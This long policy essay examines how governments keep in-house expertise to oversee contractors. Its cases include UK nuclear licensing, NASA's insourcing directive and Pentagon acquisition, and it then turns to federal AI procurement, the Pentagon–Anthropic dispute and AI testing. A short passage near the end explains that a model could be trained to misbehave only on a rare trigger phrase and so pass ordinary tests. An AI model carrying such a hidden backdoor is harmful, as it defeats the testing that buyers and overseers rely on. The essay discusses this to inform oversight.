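Britain has a stricter rule for nuclear sites. The licence to run one requires the company to keep enough suitable staff to operate safely. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) interprets this to mean that the company must remain an "intelligent customer" for any safety work it buys. It has to know what it needs and why, specify the work, supervise the contractor and review the result technically. It does not have to be able to do all the work itself, but it must keep a core of employees who understand the plant and the case for its safety, much as the engine makers understood parts they did not make.

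Before any reorganisation or staff cut that could affect safety, the company must also assess the change. ONR can order it to halt the change, and breaking a licence condition is a criminal offence. So the regulator can act when a company is about to lose its experts, instead of waiting until it makes a bad decision.

Regulators had seen the effects of losing in-house expertise at Dounreay, a nuclear research site in the north of Scotland. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, had contracted out much of the work there in the 1990s. In 1998 safety and environmental regulators audited the site and made 143 recommendations. They concluded that contracting out had weakened the authority's technical and managerial base so much that it was poorly placed to dismantle the old plants safely. The authority was a public body, which suggests that the rule is useful for governments as well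 as companies.

It would still be hard to copy elsewhere. Britain has only a few dozen licensed nuclear sites, and ONR employs specialists who can judge whether a site has enough engineers. Few government departments have an outside body with that knowledge and the power to stop them. Deciding how many engineers are enough also takes judgement, and a regulator that has lost its own specialists would have to rely on the company's.

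### NASA loses a fifth of its civil servants

In February 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to shrink, and NASA had no regulator to stop it from cutting staff. NASA offered employees early retirement and paid leave before resignation. By January 2026, more than 4,000 people, about 22 percent of its civil servants, had left, according to GAO (2026). As in the 1990s, NASA let people choose whether to go, so it had limited control over which skills it lost.

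The White House had also proposed cutting NASA's budget for fiscal year 2026 by $6 billion and cancelling 19 major projects. Congress largely rejected the cut, but by then many of the people who would have worked on those projects had left. The table shows GAO's figures for the three centres that manage 23 of NASA's 36 major projects.

| Centre | Major projects managed | Projects the White House proposed to cancel | Staff reduction by January 2026 |
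|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard Space Flight Center, Maryland | 9 | 6 | 34% |
| Marshall Space Flight Center, Alabama | 5 | 2 | 17% |
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory, California | 9 | 6 | 10% |

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's staff work for the California Institute of Technology, so the laboratory's losses are separate from the 4,000. They were in addition to about 855 layoffs in 2024. A team there building a telescope to find dangerous asteroids lost leaders and people who supported hands-on hardware development.

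Twenty-five of the 36 projects reported to GAO that the civil service losses had affected them. Most coped by giving the departed employees' duties to remaining staff. DAVINCI, a mission to Venus, lost management and engineering leaders and could not replace them that year. To stay on schedule, it cut back work meant to reduce technical risk. Its staffing recovered in 2026. Some other projects recovered less well. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) describe an electric aircraft project that NASA shut down in anticipation of the proposed budget. Congress funded it after all, but by then the contracts had ended and the staff had dispersed, so one of its two aircraft will never fly. The committee's Democrats were attacking the administration, but their account includes the project manager's email announcing the shutdown.

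Isaacman thought the coverage of the losses was overdone. In a reply that appeared in NASA Watch's *Putting Some Air Back Into NASA's Tires* (2026), he pointed out that NASA also had more than 42,000 full-time contractors, so the departures were only about 7 percent of the combined workforce. That percentage is correct, but the two groups aren't interchangeable. The people who left were civil servants, who have to check the contractors' work. If the number of contractors stayed the same, NASA went from about 2.3 contractors per civil servant to 3.

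His claim that NASA's projects had run late and over budget long before 2025 was better supported. The same GAO review, *NASA* (2026), found limited delays and cost overruns across the portfolio, although most of the projects in Artemis, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon, were under review. NASA's personnel officials told GAO that the full effect of the losses had not yet appeared. The earlier model of expertise as a stock predicts this lag. As an example of what could follow, GAO cited the Psyche asteroid mission, which launched a year late, in 2023, partly because critical jobs were unfilled. NASA had to add about $132 million to Psyche's development budget, and the mission's problems delayed a separate Venus mission by at least three years.

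### The February directive

Isaacman became administrator in December 2025, after most of these people had decided to leave. On 6 February 2026 he issued a directive to restore NASA's "core competencies" (full text in *Isaacman Wants to Restore NASA's Core Competencies*, 2026). In it, he blames NASA's dependence on contractors for eroding its internal abilities, raising risk and slowing its response to unexpected technical problems. He traces the dependence to "artificial civil servant hiring ceilings" and to the belief that contractors would be a more flexible workforce. Paul Light had told the Senate much the same about headcount limits in 2003.

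The directive gave managers 30 days to list the expertise NASA had outsourced or lost, and to propose which jobs and work it should bring in-house. Within 60 days, the personnel, procurement and finance offices had to turn the lists into a plan, with timelines, contract changes and costs. They also had to speed up hiring, improve training and mentoring, expand internships and find ways to place civil servants temporarily with companies. Each centre had to plan a workshop where staff could build prototypes. The 60 days ended in early April, but NASA told GAO that it expected to finish the work in late spring.

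The other half of the directive, on assets, required NASA's procurement office to add "right-to-repair" clauses to future contracts, and to existing ones where applicable. These would give NASA the drawings, software, parts and tools to operate and repair what it buys. The office was also to remove clauses that made NASA send replacement parts it had built itself to the supplier for inspection, even when the supplier's own part had failed to meet the specification. Obtaining data and design rights was one of the costs of taking work back in the earlier example, and these rights are cheapest to obtain before the buyer signs the contract.

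Suppose a firm will sell NASA a pump for $10 million, and expects to charge $9 million over the pump's life for repairs that cost it $5 million. If NASA asks for the drawings and the right to do the repairs, the firm will want about $14 million for the pump, to make up for the $4 million in lost profit. NASA then saves money only if it can do the repairs for less than $5 million. If they cost it $7 million, it pays $2 million more in total. Independence from the firm may still be worth that much if a launch would otherwise have to wait for the firm, or if the firm could double its repair prices once NASA depended on it.

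According to NASA Watch's *NASA Announces A New Directive*, Isaacman said in a video and a post accompanying the directive that contractors made up about 75 percent of the workforce. He also said NASA was wasting nearly $1.4 billion a year on layers of contractor management and similar costs, and could save up to $1 billion of that. The contractor share was that high partly because 4,000 civil servants left in 2025. Had they stayed, the same number of contractors would have made up about 70 percent of the workforce.

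The savings are hard to check. $1.4 billion spread over 42,000 contractors is about $33,000 each, so NASA would have to convert 30,000 positions to save $1 billion a year. If it converted only the most overpriced positions and saved $100,000 on each, it would need 10,000, which would increase its civil service by about 70 percent. In May Isaacman wrote that early pilots alone were worth more than $100 million a year. That would take about 1,000 conversions at $100,000 each, or 3,000 at $33,000. NASA was only then swearing in the first contractors it had converted, so the figure was probably a forecast.

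NASA also has to subtract the cost of changing the contracts from these savings. At a budget hearing that spring, a Republican congressman asked who would pay if NASA ended some contracts early. Isaacman replied that he could not say whether NASA was terminating any, and that it might only be using existing rights to adjust staff numbers, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school.

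### From contractor to civil servant

*A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman* (2026) set out which contractors could become NASA employees. The best candidates had worked only for NASA for years, expected to continue, and did jobs in launch, operations or critical engineering. Isaacman excluded employees of small businesses, specialists whose firms serve several customers, and jobs outside the core mission, including building maintenance, IT and cybersecurity.

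Most of these choices follow Williamson's logic. Someone who has worked only on NASA's launch equipment for 15 years has skills of little use elsewhere, and employing them through a contractor adds a fee and a layer of management. A specialist who works for several companies learns things that NASA could not teach. The exclusion of IT and cybersecurity is harder to explain, because NASA's personnel office had told GAO that these were among the critical areas where the agency lacked skills. NASA may hope to fill those gaps through NASA Force, which hires people from industry and universities for two years and has the option of keeping them. Kelman had recommended this kind of hiring, but its drawback is short tenure unless many of the recruits stay.

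Converting contractors to government employees can rebuild a workforce quickly because they already know the job, while a new engineer takes two years or more to train, as NASA learned with the Shuttle. NASA began conversions in May in mission control in Houston and, according to a memo published by NASA Watch (2026), at a software-checking facility in West Virginia. Cowing (2026) reports in *Second Insourcing Wave Starts At JSC* that a second wave in Houston was to cover flight operations, exploration and engineering, with the job postings open to all applicants. Open competition is fairer to outsiders, but a contractor who has done a job for years may not get it.

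NASA may also have lost people in the process. Keith Cowing, a former NASA biologist who runs NASA Watch, reported in May that the Launch Equipment Test Facility in Florida had converted younger engineers with degrees to civil servants, while veterans without degrees lost their jobs. He cited several employees' accounts. NASA Watch (2026) called what left with the veterans "space muscle memory". NASA replied that the report was "not true", and NASA Watch stood by it. Later that month, NASA's *Contractor to Civil Servant* (2026) profiled Kenny Heckle, who leads mechanical operations at the same facility and comes from a family of pipefitters, as one of the first converts. His profile doesn't establish what happened to the others. The dispute shows how a formal requirement, such as a degree, can exclude the hands-on knowledge that the directive was meant to recover.

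It is unclear how many contractors NASA has converted to civil servants. In April it had not yet decided how many it would hire, according to SAN's *Why NASA wants to own its brilliance once again*. In the summer Isaacman wrote that NASA was converting "thousands" of positions, without giving an exact figure. The clearest number comes from a November memo by Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, who recalled swearing in 180 new civil servants in August at the Ames centre in California. Many had already worked on NASA's missions for years. If NASA does convert thousands, it could soon match the 4,000 departures in number. About 2,800 conversions would restore the pre-2025 ratio of contractors to civil servants.

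But contractor employees who move to NASA may not know what the departed employees knew. A flight controller who makes the move keeps doing the same job, which protects NASA's ability to run missions and lets its managers direct the work without going through a firm. The move does less to help NASA judge a capsule or lander that another company has designed. NASA needs people who have designed similar hardware to do that, and most contractor employees who maintain launch equipment or staff mission control haven't.

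The November memo, reprinted in *Amit Kshatriya* (Cowing, 2026), was meant to address this. In it, Kshatriya announced NASA Builds, an effort to make the agency's ten centres work as a single production organisation and to revive its ability to make things. As an example, he used the Mercury capsule that carried the first American into orbit. A small group of government engineers in Virginia designed it in 1958, then built and tested early versions themselves. He wrote that this taught them to be "a demanding and capable customer" when industry built the capsules that flew.

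This is a direct argument for hands-on knowledge, and it comes from the official who also serves as NASA's chief engineer. Mercury is a favourable example, though, because nobody had built a crewed spacecraft in 1958, so NASA's engineers could know as much as anyone in industry after a year or two of work. SpaceX has flown astronauts for NASA since 2020, and a workshop at a NASA centre will not match that experience, but it could teach young engineers enough to ask better questions. NASA has also started to make some parts itself when suppliers run late. In September Isaacman told staff that NASA was speeding up production of one spacecraft engine by "even building components ourselves when necessary" (Cowing (2026), in *“Lengthy Note” From Jared Isaacman To NASA*).

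NASA has also tried to improve how it buys. In March Isaacman told managers to review every contract worth more than $10 million, simplify requirements that were too detailed, and check that the type of contract suited the maturity of the technology. Much of the trouble with Starliner came from using a fixed-price contract for immature technology. But GAO noted that NASA still had no estimate of the full cost of its first Artemis Moon landing, which GAO had recommended in December 2019, and new engineers will not produce one unless someone assigns them the work.

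GAO's July report describes the directive and the recruitment plans but does not assess whether they are working. GAO says it will monitor how NASA fills its skill gaps.

### The laboratories at Goddard

While NASA was hiring engineers, it was also moving others out of their laboratories. Employees said abrupt moves had left them without equipment and staff they needed to build sophisticated spacecraft (Eisner, 2026, *NASA rushed engineers out of their labs*). NASA had presented the moves as a way to cut waste, according to an earlier broadcast (Eisner, 2026, *NASA relocations could hinder agency's ability to build spacecraft*).

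The best-documented case is Goddard, which had also lost the largest share of its staff. In November 2025 its union said the centre had closed more than a third of its buildings, including about 100 laboratories, according to Physics World's *NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center hit by significant downsizing*. The consolidation had a basis in a 20-year plan for the site that NASA approved in 2019, but managers now wanted to complete the moves by March 2026 and continued them during a government shutdown, when most employees were on enforced leave.

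Cynthia Simmons, then the centre's acting director, said that the plans predated the proposed budget cuts and that managers had coordinated them with projects, so they would not affect the cost or schedule of any flight mission (*Maryland lawmakers demand answers for NASA changes at Goddard Space Flight Center*). Greenbelt News Review's *GSFC Leaders Deny Lost Capabilities While Union Attempts to Document* reports a different account from workers, who described hurried packing by people who did not know where they or their equipment were going. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, the union in its members' jobs and the managers in their own decisions, and no independent body has published an inventory of what Goddard lost.

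Both sides could be partly right. Managers can protect every mission already under way and still lose a test chamber that nobody needs until the next one. Maryland's members of Congress asked about a chamber for electromagnetic tests and the propulsion laboratory. An engineer without a laboratory can still review a contractor's results but cannot easily repeat the test, and the engineer's successors will have nowhere to learn how to do it. If the employees are right, NASA was losing places for its engineers to practise in the same year, and under the same administrator, that it was regaining staff.

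NASA may also be short of early-career staff. At the spring hearing, a Maryland congressman said NASA had taken one intern from the state, compared with 43 from Alabama and 49 from California. Isaacman agreed the number seemed low.

### Does insourcing take power from industry?

Robert Zimmerman, who had blamed Boeing rather than NASA for Starliner's problems, argued in *Isaacman issues directive to shift power back to NASA* that the directive would do harm. He thought NASA works best as a customer that buys products private companies design and own. The directive, he argued, would concentrate design in NASA again and force companies to give up technical secrets that competitors could then steal, which would discourage companies from investing. He conceded that some NASA staff had contracted out all their work and now did very little, but he would have responded by eliminating those jobs.

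The objection applies less to the conversions than to the repair clauses, because most of the people NASA plans to convert already work on its equipment or in its control rooms, and Isaacman excluded specialists whose firms have other customers. When a mission controller moves onto the government's payroll, a staffing contractor loses revenue, but SpaceX loses no design work.

Repair rights could do more damage. A company that developed a spacecraft partly with its own money, and hopes to sell flights to others, has good reason to protect its drawings. If NASA demands them, the company may raise its price or decline to bid, leaving NASA with fewer suppliers. Contrary to what Zimmerman seems to assume, giving NASA the drawings does not make them public, but NASA's engineers sometimes go to work for a competitor. The directive allows for these concerns by asking for changes to intellectual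 property terms only "to the extent reasonable". NASA could sensibly insist on repair rights for equipment it owns and operates, such as launch towers, and ask instead for test data and access to engineers when it buys a ride. Starliner's history suggests that NASA's problem with commercial capsules was a lack of data and understanding, which it could have fixed without being able to make the thrusters itself.

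Money and politics may threaten the plan more than industry does. The White House has proposed cutting NASA's budget by 23 percent in fiscal year 2027, which GAO says could prevent the hiring or lead to more departures. Kenny Evans, a science policy researcher at Rice University, told SAN he was unsure whether NASA could afford the recruits or persuade them to come. One contractor who lost a job in the 2025 cuts said working for the government did not appeal "under this environment". Estella Hernández Gillette, who leads an association of former NASA employees in Houston and has known the agency for 60 years, said such swings in hiring were "not new". Each swing makes the next recruitment harder because people with other offers remember what happened to the last group.

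### The defence acquisition workforce after 2008

The Defense Department has already tried this kind of rebuilding on a larger scale. It had cut its acquisition staff deeply in the 1990s, and by 2008 it had about 126,000 people to plan, make and oversee its purchases. That year Congress created a fund to recruit and train acquisition staff. In April 2009 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, announced that the department would add 20,000 of them by 2015, with 9,000 as new hires and 11,000 replacing contractors.

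By March 2015 the workforce had passed its overall target, reaching about 153,000, a rise of 21 percent in six and a half years. But reaching an overall target is easier than finding the specialists who are hardest to recruit, and GAO reported that December that six of the 13 career fields, including contracting and engineering, had missed their goals.

Replacing contractors went less well than hiring. In August 2010, little more than a year after announcing the plan, Gates said insourcing was not saving the department as much as it had hoped, and he restricted it in his own office and the central defence agencies. A firm's price includes overhead and profit, but a government that takes over the work must pay for pensions, office space and supervision, and the contractor's other costs do not always disappear. NASA's promise of $1 billion a year in savings deserves some caution for this reason.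 The stronger argument for insourcing is control, and a programme justified by savings is easy to cancel if they do not appear.

Results improved while the workforce grew. The department's 2016 report on its own performance found that annual cost growth on contracts for its largest weapons programmes, averaged over five years, fell from 9.1 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015. The delay is consistent with new staff needing a few years to become useful, but several other things changed at the same time. A 2009 law strengthened independent cost estimates. The department cancelled some of its most troubled programmes, including Future Combat Systems, and tighter budgets meant that it started fewer risky new ones. A portfolio of older, better-understood weapons would have shown slower cost growth even if the workforce had not grown.

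Nobody ran a comparison that would separate these causes, for example by giving extra engineers to some programme offices but not to others with similarly difficult work. The department's experience is better evidence of how long rebuilding takes. Despite a secretary who wanted the growth, a dedicated fund and an annual budget of more than half a trillion dollars, it was still short of engineers after more than six years.

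## What governments delegate to AI and who can check it

The Defense Department's new engineers oversee weapons that take a decade or more to develop, but AI models change much faster. NASA needs two years or more to train an engineer, and in that time an agency that buys an AI model may have to write new requirements, test new versions and switch suppliers.

### Tasks that agencies give to AI

US agencies publish inventories of how they use AI. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses, 69 percent more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Five large agencies accounted for over half the uses. These figures are only a rough guide, because agencies report their own uses and clearer reporting instructions explain part of the growth.

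Many of these uses are back-office work, but some affect the public directly. About half of the Social Security Administration's entries (17) help deliver services or process benefits. At the Justice Department, 170 entries support law enforcement, and at the Department of Veterans Affairs, 166 support health care.

Most software of this kind assists an official. It drafts a letter or flags a suspicious claim, and the official decides what to do next. An AI agent might gather the records, decide the claim and send the letter itself. The inventories' closest match to this distinction is the label "high-impact", for uses whose output is the principal basis for a consequential decision. Agencies gave it to 445 uses in 2025, or about 12 percent. An official may still have to approve each result, so these systems don't necessarily act alone.

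The label also misses some systems that matter. Until 2025, agencies had to flag any use of AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Under the narrower test that replaced this one, 32 uses lost their flag, including software that helps FBI field offices sort incoming threats. An FBI employee still decides what to do about a threat, but if no one reads it because the software ranked it near the bottom, the software has in practice made the decision.

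Military use is harder to see. The Pentagon used Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, to analyse intelligence through the Maven system, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a republished BBC report. The US military has confirmed using AI tools in the Iran conflict and said humans made the final decisions (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

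AI agents had reached parts of the military by the summer of 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a Pentagon team taught sailors in Hawaii to build them that summer. It also reports that in September an official complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, or to connect it to an inbox. The public evidence therefore suggests that AI mostly assists staff and that agents are at an early stage. Nearly 60 percent of the civilian uses with a known status were still pilots or not yet in service.

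Britain has published less about its use of AI. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that by January 2025 departments had published only 33 records describing their algorithmic tools. A 2023 National Audit Office survey of 87 government bodies found that 37 percent were using AI, typically for one or two tasks. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for benefit advances, which a caseworker then reviews. In late 2024 the government gave 20,000 officials an AI assistant for documents and email, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In both examples, AI assists officials, and both predate most of the AI agents now on sale.

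### Staff who can specify and evaluate AI

Among the 2025 entries that list a developer, contractors worked on 72 percent of the US systems in full use, alone or with government staff. Projects not yet deployed were split roughly evenly between contractors and agencies. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building their own systems, or that they may be able to build a prototype but need a contractor to make it work at scale. Both explanations are tentative because more than half of all entries don't list a developer.

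Few federal jobs require the skills to check these contractors. Just under 3 percent of the more than 56,000 technical jobs agencies have advertised since 2016 mention AI. The Biden administration tried to change this, and AI listings reached 318 in 2024. From the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026, agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. The two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of job, but the number of AI uses rose by more than two-thirds while recruitment fell.

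Agencies also lost existing staff. About 250,000 employees left the federal government in the cuts that began in February 2025, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). Many of the new AI specialists were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss. Nobody has established how many of them left, but GAO has reported that the Internal Revenue Service, the tax agency, lost AI staff.

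In March 2025 the General Services Administration closed 18F, a small team of technologists that built software for other agencies and advised them on how to buy it. The government lost smart-buyer skill as a result, because agencies without their own software engineers could no longer ask 18F whether a bid made sense.

The administration has since launched the US Tech Force, which brings technologists into government for two years. Like NASA Force, it recruits from industry, as Kelman advised, but keeps people only briefly. Brookings adds that career staff who dislike a change can wait for the newcomers to leave.

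In a 2023 survey, 70 percent of British government bodies said that a lack of skills was a barrier to using AI, and about half of the digital and data jobs that the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled.

### Rules for buying AI

The main federal rules for buying AI are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, an April 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). A supplier may not train its commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. To prevent lock-in, contracts should cover how the agency can move its data and models elsewhere, how the supplier will pass on knowledge, and how the supplier sets prices. The memo also tells agencies to consider making contractors disclose when they use AI to do other work.

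These terms protect an agency's own material better than they protect its access to the model. A company that spent billions of dollars training a model will not hand it over when a contract ends. The agency can leave with its data, its instructions to the model and, if it has kept them, its test cases with known answers. The test cases may be the most useful, because the agency can run them on a rival model and quickly see which tasks that model does worse.

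The memo does not apply to national security systems. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, has its own policy. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. That clause led to the government's first serious attempt to drop a major AI supplier.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

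Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By 2025 they had a special version, Claude Gov, and an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see what the Pentagon did with the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

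In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and the company gave up most of them but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepted in a public statement that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". In an earlier email he had written that the limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

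The Pentagon said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic had prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and said the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier set limits that the law does not. Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto. In public he accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

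Part of this dispute was about authority, which technical skill could not settle. But Amodei also said Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that was a factual question about a product the Pentagon had been using for nearly two years. A buyer able to test the model on that task could have judged the claim for itself.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, and it refused. That day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave those that relied on them, like the Pentagon, six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk" and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

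### What the courts decided

The designation rested on two laws, so two courts reviewed it. The table compares Judge Rita Lin's August ruling in California with the September ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the September ruling.

| Point at issue | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
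|---|---|---|
| Result | set the designation aside | upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| What counts as a risk | an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | anyone might manipulate a product so as to deny its use, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | to punish Anthropic for its public criticism | because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

The rulings are compatible on what the two laws mean. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the rulings conflict on the government's motive, and therefore on free speech.

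Both courts also considered how much control a supplier has over a model after delivery. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of technology, had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a new version with harmful behaviour trained into it. Judge Lin noted that the government had not explained in its file why the Pentagon's own tests would miss such a change. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, leaving distrust of the company as its only remaining argument.

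The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to new versions. It reasoned that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and so has to keep accepting new models from a company whose training decides how they behave. This fairly describes the buyer's position, but it applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She also warned that the next supplier would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat. If companies respond by staying out of defence work, the Pentagon will have fewer suppliers.

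On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

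### Replacing Claude

Some civilian agencies were able to stop using Claude almost at once because their staff mostly used it as a separate tool, which an administrator can switch off. The government's personnel office blocked it the same day, and the Treasury had removed it within a week.

The Pentagon took longer. On 10 September, about a week after the 180 days ran out, Michael said about 90 percent of its classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said Maven had switched months earlier, although the BBC's October report describes that move as more recent. In October Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, the company behind Maven, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

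The change took about seven months. It may not have needed that long, since Judge Lin suspended the orders against Anthropic in March, though she left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. It was still quick compared with the submarine and probation cases. OpenAI, xAI and Google already sold similar models, so the Pentagon did not have to wait for anyone to relearn a lost skill.

How well the replacements work is less clear. Michael said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had written the memo justifying the designation, and Palantir has a contract to protect. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on the government systems, not to the models, so the comparison is little help in judging whether Claude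 was better.

Other companies also sold the government products that contained Claude, and some contractors had used Claude to make products that do not contain it. If a firm used Claude to write part of a program that tracks spare parts, for example, that code stays in the program after the firm stops using Claude. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance" about such cases, and that some would have to re-engineer what they sold. Contractors therefore bore part of the cost of the switch and may try to recover it by charging more later.

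The Pentagon apparently did not know everywhere Claude was in use. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could choose a clean break to avoid "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor. That may have been a sensible way to save time, but an agency can't confirm that it has removed a product without a list of where it is used. Following OMB's advice to make contractors disclose their AI use would help build that list.

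The Pentagon exited by changing suppliers. It took none of the work back in-house, and Palantir still ran Maven. Replacing the model inside Maven was probably much easier than replacing Palantir would be, because Palantir's engineers could connect the new model to a system they already understood. Michael called it a mistake, regardless of the dispute, for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model".

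Having several suppliers helps only while they offer much the same thing. If one company has a capability that its rivals lack, even a government determined to drop that company may want to keep buying from it. In April, weeks after the government called Anthropic a security risk, the company announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity work. Senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it, and Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it.

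### Government testing of AI models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, can test the most advanced AI models itself. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute describes having two OpenAI models attack a simulated company network. Its staff had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. Both models broke in without help in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

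The institute still needs the companies to cooperate, since only the developer can supply a closed model before release or with its safeguards off. It also has to keep building harder tests as the models improve.

The United States has a looser arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licence, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

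In early November, the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how thorough the tests are or whether the results reach the agencies that buy the models.

### What a test can tell an agency

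Pre-release tests mostly measure whether a model could do something dangerous. A benefits office that wants an AI agent to decide claims needs to know how often the agent gets ordinary claims wrong. A model that can break into a network can still misread a payslip. Only a test on the kind of work the office does will show the error rate, and someone who knows the benefit rules has to supply the correct answers.

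The number of cases also matters. Suppose the office tries the system on n past claims and it gets them all right. The true error rate, p, could still be as high as the value that would produce a perfect score one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

| Test claims, all correct | Highest error rate still plausible | Wrong decisions in a million claims at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
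| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A flawless demonstration on 30 claims is weak evidence that a system is accurate. Test results are also a reliable guide only while the test claims resemble future ones, which stops being true when the rules change or claimants learn what the system checks for. The office has to run the test again when the supplier replaces the model.

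Agents need longer tests than assistants because their errors can build up. If an agent gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time and a claim takes 50 steps, about 5 percent of claims will contain a mistake, unless the agent or an official catches it.

The Pentagon does run proper acceptance tests on models for its own purposes. Before it puts a new version of Claude into use, the department and outside cloud companies give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic answers questions but does not run or supervise the tests, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

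Even so, testing would probably not catch the deliberate sabotage that government lawyers described. A saboteur could train a model to misbehave only when its input contained a rare phrase, and the model would still pass 30,000 ordinary tests. Finding such a trigger takes specialists who can study the model's internal workings, and they may not succeed. The Pentagon therefore has some reason to care whether it trusts a supplier, but this limit on testing applies to every company's models.

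Civilian agencies' records are much less complete. OMB requires these agencies to report on testing, monitoring and appeals for high-impact AI systems, but Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85 percent of those in use in 2025. Some agencies may have done the work without recording it, and agencies had until April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place. But for most of these systems, an outsider cannot tell from the published inventory whether anyone tested them properly before they went into use.

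## Would delegating to AI agents remove the competence to oversee them?

A benefits office can test an AI agent today because it employs people who have decided claims and know the right answers. Those people will eventually retire, and if the agent has taken over all the claims, their successors will never have decided one. When the benefit rules change, the office may have nobody who can write a new test.

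This argument depends on four claims: checking work takes competence in that kind of work; people gain and keep that competence by doing the work; an agency's people stop doing the work once the agency delegates it to AI; and the agency cannot get the competence in any other way, such as by hiring experienced people or using a second AI system to check the first. If all four are true, a state that delegates to AI agents will lose the ability to oversee them, but any of the claims could be false for a particular kind of work.

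### A second wave after privatisation

In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, Goodwin and Salem (2026) call AI a "second wave" after privatisation. The first wave replaced public employees with private ones, and AI replaces both with systems that private companies develop. They are mainly concerned about democratic accountability, because career officials can recognise and resist an unlawful order. They mention lost expertise only in passing, but their comparison suggests why AI might erode it more than privatisation did. When NASA handed Shuttle operations to a contractor, the contractor's employees got the hands-on practice, but if an AI agent had taken over the work, nobody would have got it.

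Goodwin and Salem want the civil service to be able to design and develop its own AI tools. That would give the government people who understand AI, but the government would also need people who understand tax to check an agent that decides tax cases.

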